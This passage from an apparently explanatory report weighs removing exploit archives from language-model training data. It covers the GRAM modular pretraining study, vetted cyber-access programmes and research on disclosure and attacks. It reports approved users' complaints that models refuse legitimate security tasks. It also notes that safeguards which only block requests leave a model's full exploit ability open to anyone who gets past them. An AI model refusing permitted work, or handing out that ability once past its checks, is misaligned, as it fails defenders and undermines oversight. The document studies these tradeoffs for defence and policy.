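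To test whether filtering makes a model's code less secure, a developer could train two small models, one with the archives and one without, on otherwise identical data, and ask both to write programs like Larkspur. If the filtered model left out more permission checks, that would count against filtering even for a developer who cared only about preventing attacks.

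## The case for removing only part, or only from some models

The arguments on both sides apply more strongly to some documents, models and users than to others. Culp objected to published exploits but not to advisories. UK AISI worries most about model weights that can't be recalled once released. Penetration testers need exploits, but the office manager who asks whether Larkspur 4.1 is safe does not. A developer could therefore compromise by filtering according to the content, how it releases the model, or who uses the model.

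### Keeping the advisories and removing the exploits

A filter based on content would remove Larkspur's proof of concept from the training data but keep the CVE record, the advisory, the patch and the detection rule. The strongest argument for it is that it would remove the documents that help attackers most, with little harm to most defenders. The office manager would still get a direct answer, and the model would still learn which mistakes to avoid when writing code.

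AI companies already treat exploit code as the riskier part of security work when they decide what people may do with their models. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone can use the company's generally available models to patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. People who analyse malware or write detection rules can apply for a first level of approval, and exploit development needs a higher one. OpenAI's Daybreak programme makes nearly the same distinction. But these rules govern requests, so they don't show that a model would write worse exploits if it had never been trained on any.

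The patch and the detection rule reveal much of what an exploit would, and a strong model may need little more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel. Removing exploits probably matters more for weaker models, which have more to gain from worked examples.

The line is also awkward for defenders, who can use exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Attackers may have no way to reach the flaw, or it may matter only in a rare configuration.

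### Filtering only the open-weight models

The second compromise is to filter the archives only from open-weight models, where other safeguards are weakest. A company that hosts its model can keep the archives in the training data to help defenders, because it has other ways to limit misuse and can quickly adjust its rules if they block too much or too little. For an open-weight model, filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that stays with every copy.

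A company that hosts its own model can change how it handles risky requests after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios, it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Risky requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. She said Anthropic expected this to become less common. Moonshot can't make a similar adjustment to the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

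Between them, Moonshot and Anthropic roughly follow this compromise, though Anthropic hasn't relied on blocking alone. It also experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

Filtering only the open models would give a weaker tool to some security researchers who have good reasons to choose them. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a leak before the fix is ready exposes everyone who runs the software. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-day exploits, told reporters that colleagues use hosted models mainly to work out how compiled programs function, but prefer local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, so that the material never leaves the company's own machines.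 Crowdfense is not a typical defender, but a hospital or a software maker with an unfixed flaw has the same reason to keep its data in-house.

Filtering the archives only from open-weight models also has drawbacks. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights has an unfiltered open model. A company that wants to offer both hosted and open-weight models would have to train two large models, one with the archives and one without.

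### One model with a part that switches off

The third compromise gives ordinary users a model without the knowledge and vetted defenders a model with it. The obvious way to do this also needs a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces all the versions from one run.

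A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a large block of weights that transforms whatever comes in and passes on the result. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and puts several much smaller blocks, the modules, beside it, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · security(x) + …

Here x is what enters the layer, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

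The developer labels the training text by subject. On a batch of security text, the core and the security module make the prediction together. Training then always adjusts the security module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so much of the security-specific knowledge collects in the module. On general text, training always adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module, so the core learns to work with or without one.

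After training, the developer can set m₂ to 0. The rest of the model then behaves much like one that never saw the security text, though not exactly, because training on that text sometimes adjusted the core. Roland and colleagues could also set a module's m anywhere between 0 and 1. As m increased, the model's skill in that subject rose smoothly while its general performance stayed flat.

In one of their tests, they trained a small model on children's stories, with a separate module for stories about alien encounters. They then gave it an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. With the module on, Samuel meets a small glowing alien. With the module off, he finds tiny robots working in the fields instead, and the story is about as fluent.

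### Measuring what the model has lost

The study scores models by prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects because the last small improvements take far more training than the first large ones. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a "compute ratio", which relates it to the compute used to train an ordinary model on all the data.

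Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.0 on security papers, while a filtered model ends with a loss of 2.3. If the ordinary model reached 2.3 at step 4,000, the filtered model's compute ratio is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.4. This means the filtered model predicts security papers as well as the ordinary model did after 40% of its training.

Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the model should know and 0 for everything it shouldn't. In practice it never gets near 0, because a model that has learned English from other text will predict a security paper fairly well.

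### What the study found

The main experiments used web text, ordinary program code and general research papers as the core data. The four restricted subjects were virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Together they made up about 1% of the training text. The models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

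The team compared GRAM with actually filtering the data, using five versions of the model. One had general knowledge only, and the other four each kept one of the restricted subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects a version was meant to keep, and on those it was meant to lose.

For the children's stories, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. After a little fine-tuning on those topics, the ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87. Unlearning lowered the ratio only to 0.84, and the same fine-tuning brought it back to 0.98, so unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

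These losses are modest and come from a tiny model, but removal worked better as models grew. On the real subjects, larger filtered models fell further behind the ordinary model on the subjects removed from their training data and stayed level on the rest. GRAM followed the same pattern. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model trained on any subject mostly learns general language, which it can pick up from other text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject. This trend is encouraging for filtering in general as well as for GRAM, but the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the comparison across sizes covered only the version that kept virology and lost the other three subjects.

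GRAM's best-known result is that it made five versions of a model with about a fifth of the computing that filtering needed. Filtering took a separate training run for each version, while GRAM took one run of about the same size for all five. The saving depends on how many versions a developer wants. A developer that wanted only two, one with security knowledge and one without, would save about half.

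A simpler method saved just as much. The team trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. In the main comparison this did about as well as GRAM, though Roland and colleagues point out that adapters work well with such small amounts of specialist text. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once. Its four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and a subject's score stayed steady when the others were on, whereas the adapters tended to interfere with one another.

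### When half the labels are missing

All of this assumes that the developer knows which text belongs to which subject. That is hard to know for vulnerability archives, because people copy them so widely that a filter will miss some of the copies. Roland and colleagues tested a version of this problem by hiding the labels on half the training data for a 400-million-parameter model.

The filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model still learned the restricted subjects from unlabelled text about them. The filtered model's average compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, the same as the adapters'. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, a much larger loss of restricted knowledge, and its general performance was only slightly lower than the filtered model's (0.96 against 0.99).

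For unlabelled text, GRAM instead switched on and adjusted the core and every module at once. The team's explanation for the result is that a module already specialised in a subject from labelled examples tends to absorb similar unlabelled text. If Larkspur's proof of concept appeared unlabelled on a blog, much of what the model learned from it might then still end up in the security module.

This is the study's most useful result for the archives, but they would be a harder test because the text with hidden labels came from the same collections as the labelled text. An exploit printed in a lecture, or a write-up in another language, may look too different from the labelled text for the module to absorb. The team also had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good performance, and it hasn't tested its explanation directly.

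### Why exploit archives may be harder

The study's security text came from research papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and included no exploit archives. Roland and colleagues illustrate the effect of removal with a sentence about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying things. Models without the security knowledge were worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". That result falls far short of showing that a model would lose the ability to break into an office that runs an old version of Larkspur.

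The team also did not ask any model to exploit anything. Prediction loss usually tracks task performance, but a model could get worse at predicting security papers and remain just as good at writing exploits, particularly if it learned that skill from other data.

That is quite possible, because the core data contained about 60 times as much ordinary program code as security text. A model learns from code how permission checks work, and someone who understands permission checks can often see what happens without one. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible "regardless of method" when a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Hacking and programming overlap much more than virology and children's stories do.

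The team also doesn't know whether the results hold for the largest models, or whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation. Even so, GRAM could serve the second compromise as well as the third. From a single training run, a developer could keep the security module for vetted users of its hosted model and delete the module before releasing the weights to everyone else.

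### Vetted access today

Anthropic and OpenAI already let vetted defenders do more with their models than other users can, but they do this by controlling use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Approval relaxes those blocks. OpenAI likewise describes Daybreak mainly as a programme of "reduced refusals".

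| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
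| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Sorting and checking flaws, malware analysis, detection rules, testing patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |

Anthropic's own test results show how this differs from removing knowledge. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes a test that simulates multistage attacks. The safeguards on the generally available model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. The safeguards left the model's ability intact, so anyone who got past them would have had all of it. If an attacker got past the safeguards on a model with its security module switched off, they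 would reach a less knowledgeable model, assuming the removal worked.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for security work, is a partial exception. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Vetted users therefore get skill that others lack, which is close to the third compromise. But OpenAI achieved this by building a specialist model, and Astra can still do much of the same work for Daybreak Red customers. At first, OpenAI is offering GPT-6 Cyber only to some of those customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

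OpenAI justifies giving defenders access by arguing, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that there is a "defender's window", a limited period in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. If that is right, a vetting programme has to admit defenders quickly as well as carefully.

### Who gets in

The lower levels are fairly open. Todd lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and open-source maintainers among those eligible for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Individual applicants need a government photo ID. For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI asks individuals for an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers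 to express interest in subsidised access.

Access for exploit development is much harder to get. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing recognised evidence, such as status as a CVE Numbering Authority or a recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Even with that access, it prohibits some activity, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

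Independent researchers are the most clearly disadvantaged, since neither company lets individuals apply for the level that covers exploit development. Someone working alone, as the discoverer of the Larkspur flaw may have been, can get help checking a flaw but not with the full range of offensive work. Daybreak Blue members also don't get looser safeguards on newer models, since OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer has Red approval.

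In July, Antipov collected complaints from people inside and outside the programmes, partly from TechCrunch's reporting. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task. Approved users said the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Anthropic has since widened its programme, but it still warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

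Admitted researchers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps most participants' data to look for misuse. In the autumn, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That may not be enough to reassure a researcher who knows of an undisclosed flaw.

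Modular training wouldn't settle who deserves access, because someone would still have to decide which users get the security module. But it might make exclusion less frustrating. A developer that trusted the removal could relax the blocks for users without the module, and the engineer at the smartphone supplier would get a less expert answer instead of none.

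## Whether publishing vulnerability information increases attacks

Culp blamed published exploits for the worms of 2001, and Schneier credited publication with making vendors fix their products, but neither had much data. Since then, economists and security researchers have counted attacks on flaws before and after disclosure. Their work gives a rough idea of how much attackers gain from publication, which is a starting point for judging what they might gain from a model trained on the same material.

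It is difficult to measure whether publishing a flaw increases attacks on it, because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. They tend to publish, patch and write exploits for flaws that matter, and attackers prefer those flaws too. Finding more attacks on published flaws would therefore be weak evidence that publication causes attacks. The better studies follow the same flaw over time or compare flaws that researchers disclosed in different ways.

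### Counting attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are decoy computers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to one, so attacks are easy to pick out. They analyzed recorded traffic to 14 honeypots from nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database of about 6,000 and used detection rules to count the attempts to exploit each one.

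In the first period, 38 of the flaws were still secret, 80 were public without a patch, and 210 had a patch. The team could count attacks on the secret flaws because it analysed the stored traffic after most of those flaws had become public.

The researchers started from a simple model of an attacker's decision. Suppose an attacker makes k attempts on machines chosen at random. A share n of all machines have the flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those have installed the fix. Then:

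expected successes = k · n · (1 − θ)

If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, 2% of machines run Larkspur and half of those are patched, the attacker can expect 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 successes. The attack is worthwhile if those successes are worth more than the cost of the attempts plus the fixed cost of obtaining an exploit.

Publication affects this calculation in two ways. It informs more attackers of the flaw and makes an exploit easier to obtain, but it also leads some users to take precautions. A patch similarly protects the people who install it while giving attackers information about the flaw. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the team examined the data.

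Its estimates all suggest that publication increases attacks, but they differ on how much and on whether a patch then helps. The table gives the change in attacks per host per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average change between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, with an apparent sign error corrected | about +0.25 | about 0 |
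| Regression that compares each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The paper's table of changes appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the table lists this as a rise of 1.96, and the averages include that figure. Correcting the sign removes about two-thirds of the estimated effect of publication and nearly all of the estimated benefit of patching.

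A further regression accounted for how long each flaw had been public or patched. Attacks jumped on publication and then declined. They fell sharply when a flaw that was already public was patched, then slowly rose again. About half of the flaws were announced and patched on the same day, and for these, attacks rose at first and then gradually fell. This pattern is plausible, but the estimated sizes are not, because the regression implies that a patch prevents about 31 attacks per host per day, while published flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45.

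Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a few popular ones could account for most of these results. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted attempts rather than damage, and that honeypots attract too many trivial attacks and miss attackers who choose their victims. The study is reasonable evidence that publication increases attacks somewhat, but poor evidence of how much.

### How a patch informs attackers

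Among the flaws that drew attacks, the first attack came on average 16 days after publication if a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days after if there was no patch. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches help attackers develop exploits faster.

Someone who reads only Larkspur's CVE record learns that a permission check is missing but still has to find out where, which the patch would show. Even when a vendor releases only a finished program, an attacker can compare the old and new versions and study what changed.

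This is worth an attacker's time only if many users are slow to update, and they are. *Security holes... Who cares?*, a 2003 paper by Eric Rescorla that the honeypot team cites, found that a large share of users had not taken adequate precautions even weeks after a warning. Patching is still slow. According to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), Verizon's annual data breach report found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days, and that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability.

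However, the figures of 16 and 40 days are weak evidence on their own. Vendors may hurry to patch the flaws that attackers most want to use, and those flaws would draw early attacks anyway. The honeypot recordings also had gaps of up to about four months, so they could easily have missed a first attack. No unpatched flaw in the sample was attacked until it had been public for 95 days, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 40 days.

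The idea that patches inform attackers doesn't depend on these numbers, though, and recent evidence from Google also supports it. This is a problem for proposals to filter only exploit archives, because the patches would stay in the training data.

### Faster attacks, but the same number

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham studied real companies instead of decoys. For their 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they matched alerts from a security provider's clients in 2006 and 2007 to records in the NVD. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. The researchers compared flaws given full disclosure with flaws given limited disclosure, which gives vendors and their customers time to prepare.

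The study modeled the spread of attacks much like the spread of a new product through a population. One statistical model estimated how quickly attacks on a flaw spread from firm to firm. Another estimated the risk that a firm not yet attacked would be attacked on a given day, and a third estimated the total number of attacks.

The 2015 paper found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and raised the daily risk of a first attack. It did not change the total volume of attacks, because attackers started earlier and were more active for a while but lost interest sooner. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012), a conference paper, had already reported the faster spread and the higher risk.

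More firms can come under attack without any increase in the total number of attacks if each firm receives fewer. For example, 1,000 attempts could be spread across 50 firms at 20 each, or across 80 firms at an average of 12.5 each.

Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, full disclosure can increase harm by making attacks happen earlier, when more machines are unpatched. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on Larkspur's flaw under either limited or full disclosure, and that 80% of offices are unpatched in the first month and 30% afterwards. After limited disclosure, 200 attempts come in the first month and 800 later, so 160 + 240 = 400 reach an unpatched office. After full disclosure, 600 come in the first month and 400 later, so 480 + 120 = 600 reach one. These figures are invented, but they show how full disclosure could cause 50% more damage with the same number of attacks.

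Full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* suggests that attackers may deliberately concentrate on busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If that still holds, the doubling of new CVE records in 2026 would make careless disclosure more dangerous than it was in 2007.

The study's comparison may be skewed because the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, and those who chose full disclosure may have found different kinds of flaws. Intrusion detection also depends on rules, which are easier to write once the details are public, so some attacks that seem to have happened earlier may only have been detected earlier. Most importantly, the study compares two ways of disclosing a flaw, so it can't show what would have happened if the flaw had stayed secret.

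### Attacks before disclosure

Some attackers know about a flaw before anyone publishes it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) traced these attackers' past activity using records from the antivirus company Symantec, where they both worked. The records listed programs that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers.

They started with flaws that had CVE numbers and found the malicious files that Symantec's products had linked to each one. Then they searched the download records for those files. If a file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been exploiting the flaw as a zero-day.

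The search found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 11 of them were not previously known to have been zero-days. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. These durations are minimums, because the records can miss the start of an attack. The findings support Schneier's point that secrecy doesn't keep a flaw from every attacker.

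But most of these attacks were small before disclosure, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely reason is that other criminals copied exploits that had already worked.

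The study had no comparison group, and it counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterward. That difference might explain a doubling, but hardly a 100,000-fold increase. The increases are so large partly because some of the starting numbers were low. An attack that goes from one computer to 1,000 has grown a thousandfold but is still small.

These flaws were also unusual because someone had a working exploit before disclosure. If the researcher was the first person to find Larkspur's flaw, the more relevant figure is how soon attackers start using a flaw after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras looked at flaws that criminals eventually used in attacks on Symantec's customers. Excluding the zero-days, they found that attackers had started using 42% of these flaws within 30 days of disclosure. Most published flaws are never used in such attacks.

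### Descriptions and exploit code

The proposal to remove only exploit archives assumes that exploit code helps attackers much more than a description does. Studies so far barely test this. Arora and colleagues included a variable for whether an exploit was publicly available and found no significant effect. But they counted written explanations as exploits, and their regression already had a separate term for almost every attacked flaw, which left very little variation for the exploit variable to explain.

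The Symantec study has some indirect evidence. Public databases listed an exploit for only four of its 18 zero-days, in each case dated within a day of disclosure, although attackers had been using their own exploits for months or years. After disclosure, attacks also rose on at least two flaws for which the databases listed no exploit, so criminals evidently had other sources. Bilge and Dumitras also cite Stefan Frei's work on three exploit archives, which found that 94% of the exploits were written within 30 days of disclosure, but they point out that attackers don't always use the code in such archives.

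More recent figures confirm that most public exploits go unused. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. In 2025 it added 884 flaws to its list of flaws attackers are known to have used, and about 420 of these had 2025 numbers. Even if all 420 had public exploits, attackers are known to have used only about 4% of the 10,480 flaws.

The true share could be higher, since many attacks go unnoticed, or lower, since some of the 420 may have had no public exploit. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Public exploit code is therefore not enough to attract attackers, who don't always need it.

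For comparison, the 420 flaws are a little under 1% of all the CVE records published in 2025. A security team deciding what to patch first might reasonably treat public exploit code as a warning sign, but that doesn't mean the code causes attacks. People write exploits for flaws that look serious and easy to use, and attackers choose flaws for the same reasons. To test whether publishing the code increases attacks, a researcher would need pairs of similar flaws, one with public code and one without, and would have to know that attackers had not written their own.

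Counting exploits also exaggerates how much useful code the archives hold. VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in 2025 to AI-generated proof-of-concept code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading. An attacker who copied the flawed code would waste time, and a model trained on it might learn to reproduce its errors.

### Patches also come sooner

Any increase in attacks has to be weighed against the effect of disclosure on vendors. Arora and Telang studied this effect in separate work with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, first presented in 2005 and published in a journal in 2010. They used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a site that published software flaws. They report that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier, and that vendors were quicker still when CERT made the disclosure.

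Vendors have a financial reason to hurry. The honeypot paper also cites a study by Telang and Sunil Wattal that found software companies lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products. This fits Schneier's account of a vendor that treats flaws as a public relations problem.

Publicity doesn't always get vendors to patch flaws quickly, however. According to Bilge and Dumitras, Frei found that both Microsoft and Apple had left some flaws unpatched 180 days after disclosure. In a 2004 paper, Rescorla found little sign that discovering flaws improved software quality, since so many others remained, and concluded that the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh its drawbacks.

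Arora and Telang reached a more moderate conclusion in a theoretical paper with Hao Xu. They argued that setting a deadline for disclosure works better than either secrecy or instant disclosure because it pressures the vendor while leaving time to write a patch. Coordinated disclosure works roughly this way today. Publication can increase attacks and speed up patches at the same time, and none of these studies measures both effects well enough to show which matters more.

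### The figures for 2026

Since these studies, language models have helped find more flaws and made them easier to exploit. The recent evidence comes mostly from companies that sell security data or services, including VulnCheck, Google and Rapid7. These companies have better access to data on attacks than most academics do, but they benefit if customers worry about exploits, and they don't all count the same things.

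| Source | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | New high-severity or critical flaws with confirmed attacks | 71 in 2024, 146 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with their first known attack in the period | 495 in the first half of 2026, up 10% on the previous six months |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 in 2025, 141 in January to August 2026 |

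Rapid7 (2026) reports that attackers often exploit serious flaws within days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a less alarming account. The number of published flaws rose 45% from one half-year to the next, much faster than the number of newly exploited ones. As a result, newly exploited flaws equaled only 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

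The percentage fell because the number of published flaws grew so quickly, even though attackers found more flaws to use than before. The fall therefore doesn't mean that computers are safer. The figures also count each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one office or a million.

VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to the first known attack had dropped from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may be working faster, or the median may have dropped because they have many more recent flaws to choose from. The number of attacks in the first month after publication held steady, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that attackers are working faster.

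For 23% of the exploited flaws, the first known attack came on or before the day the CVE record was published, compared with about 29% in 2025. Publishing the record can't have caused those attacks, but some other disclosure might have. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the publication date only as a stand-in for when defenders learn of a flaw, and the details may already have appeared in a patch or on a blog.

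Attackers also concentrate on certain kinds of software. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that 163 of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and 68 were in network edge devices such as firewalls. Most records in the archives describe software that few attackers seem interested in.

Garrity looked separately at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not support the strongest warnings about AI and hacking, but noted that attacks often come months after publication. The data also stop in June, before the surge of disclosures that people called "Black October".

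Google's figures run two months later and look worse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The 141 flaws in eight months average about 18 a month, two-thirds more than in 2025. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the company attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning known, high-risk flaws into exploits, rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

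One of its examples was a flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust, which an AI research agent had found on its own. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Its researchers thought attackers might be using language models to compare software versions and study patches, advisories and proofs of concept, because this is easier than finding new flaws. If they are right, models are strengthening the effect that the honeypot researchers suspected in 2003, using documents that attackers give them.

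VulnCheck's and Google's figures can both be right, because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only just started using, while Google counts only those disclosed in the same period. VulnCheck's list is also much broader than some others. Its researchers saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against machines the company had deliberately left vulnerable, and CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61. Estimates of how many flaws attackers use therefore depend heavily on who collects the data.

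### From publication to training data

All of these studies measure the effect of publishing information or of changing how it is published. A training filter leaves the information public. If the researcher had never told anyone about Larkspur's flaw, attackers could not have read about it and no model could have learned of it. A filter only keeps models from learning of it, so for any one flaw it should prevent no more attacks than complete secrecy would.

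The benefit of filtering can be no larger than the increase in attacks that publication causes, but the studies don't provide a reliable estimate of that increase. The honeypot estimates are shaky, and Mitra and Ransbotham compared two kinds of disclosure rather than disclosure with nondisclosure. The research also predates language models, which may help attackers gain more from publication than they did in 2003 or 2007. If so, the upper limit on the benefit would be higher.

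Studies that count attacks on a flaw before and after its disclosure can't detect whether publishing it also helped attackers exploit other flaws, because they can't trace an attack back to what the attacker learned from earlier disclosures. A model that trains on thousands of old permission errors, for example, might get better at exploiting a new one that nobody has written about. This general skill is probably the most important thing a filter might remove.

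Individual records matter less because attackers can exploit a flaw before any model trained on its record is released. The newest records in Opus 5's training data were about two months old at its release, and by then attackers had already started exploiting the flaws that they exploit within a month. A filter could hardly have affected the attacks on the BeyondTrust flaw in its first week, because it's likely that no released model had trained on its record by then.

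Filtering individual records could make more difference to attacks that come long after a flaw is made public. Half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data for early 2026 had been public for more than 80 days before the first known attack, and criminals keep using some flaws for years. An office that hasn't updated Larkspur since 2023 is exposed to a flaw that a current model may well have memorized, although by that time an attacker could just as easily look it up.

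## Whether filtering removes an ability or only delays relearning

A filter can prevent attacks only if it makes the model worse at helping with them. If the weights are public, the model also has to stay worse when someone tries to teach it what the filter removed. Several groups have tested this since 2025, with results that can look contradictory. One group's filtered models stayed worse through about 300 million tokens of retraining, while another group's model caught up after 100,000.

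These groups removed text about weapons, biology or medicine, or the sequences of viral proteins. None removed an exploit archive, so their results apply to hacking only as far as hacking resembles those subjects.

### Three measurements

Suppose a school drops chemistry and someone wants to know what its seventeen-year-olds have lost. She could give them a chemistry exam. She could also find the age at which pupils at an ordinary school do equally badly, which might be seven, or give the seventeen-year-olds a chemistry textbook and count the weeks until they catch up. They won't need the ten years between those ages, because they can already read, do algebra and study.

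Researchers measure the effect of filtering on a language model in three ways. They test the filtered model on the ability in question. They also estimate how much pretraining compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same score, as with the compute ratio in the GRAM study. Finally, they measure how much further training the filtered model needs to relearn the ability. This last measure matters most when an attacker has the weights, while the test score matters more for people who use the model without further training.

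Rathi and Radford took all three measurements in one study. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They removed whole medical documents for some models and filtered individual tokens for others, so that a page about farming would lose only its sentence on vaccines.

On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. The token-filtered models were also very bad at answering ordinary health questions, and one filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

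Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. They call these 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns. Their models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the 7,000-fold figure, the study's best known, apparently depends on extending a trend line well below their smallest model.

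An attacker would undo the filter by fine-tuning the model directly on medical text, not by training it on 7,000 times as much filtered text, so neither figure measures how hard the filter is to undo. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models this way, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Relearning therefore took nearly nine times as many tokens (13 / 1.5) after token filtering as after document filtering. On the compute measure, the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200 (7,000 / 30).

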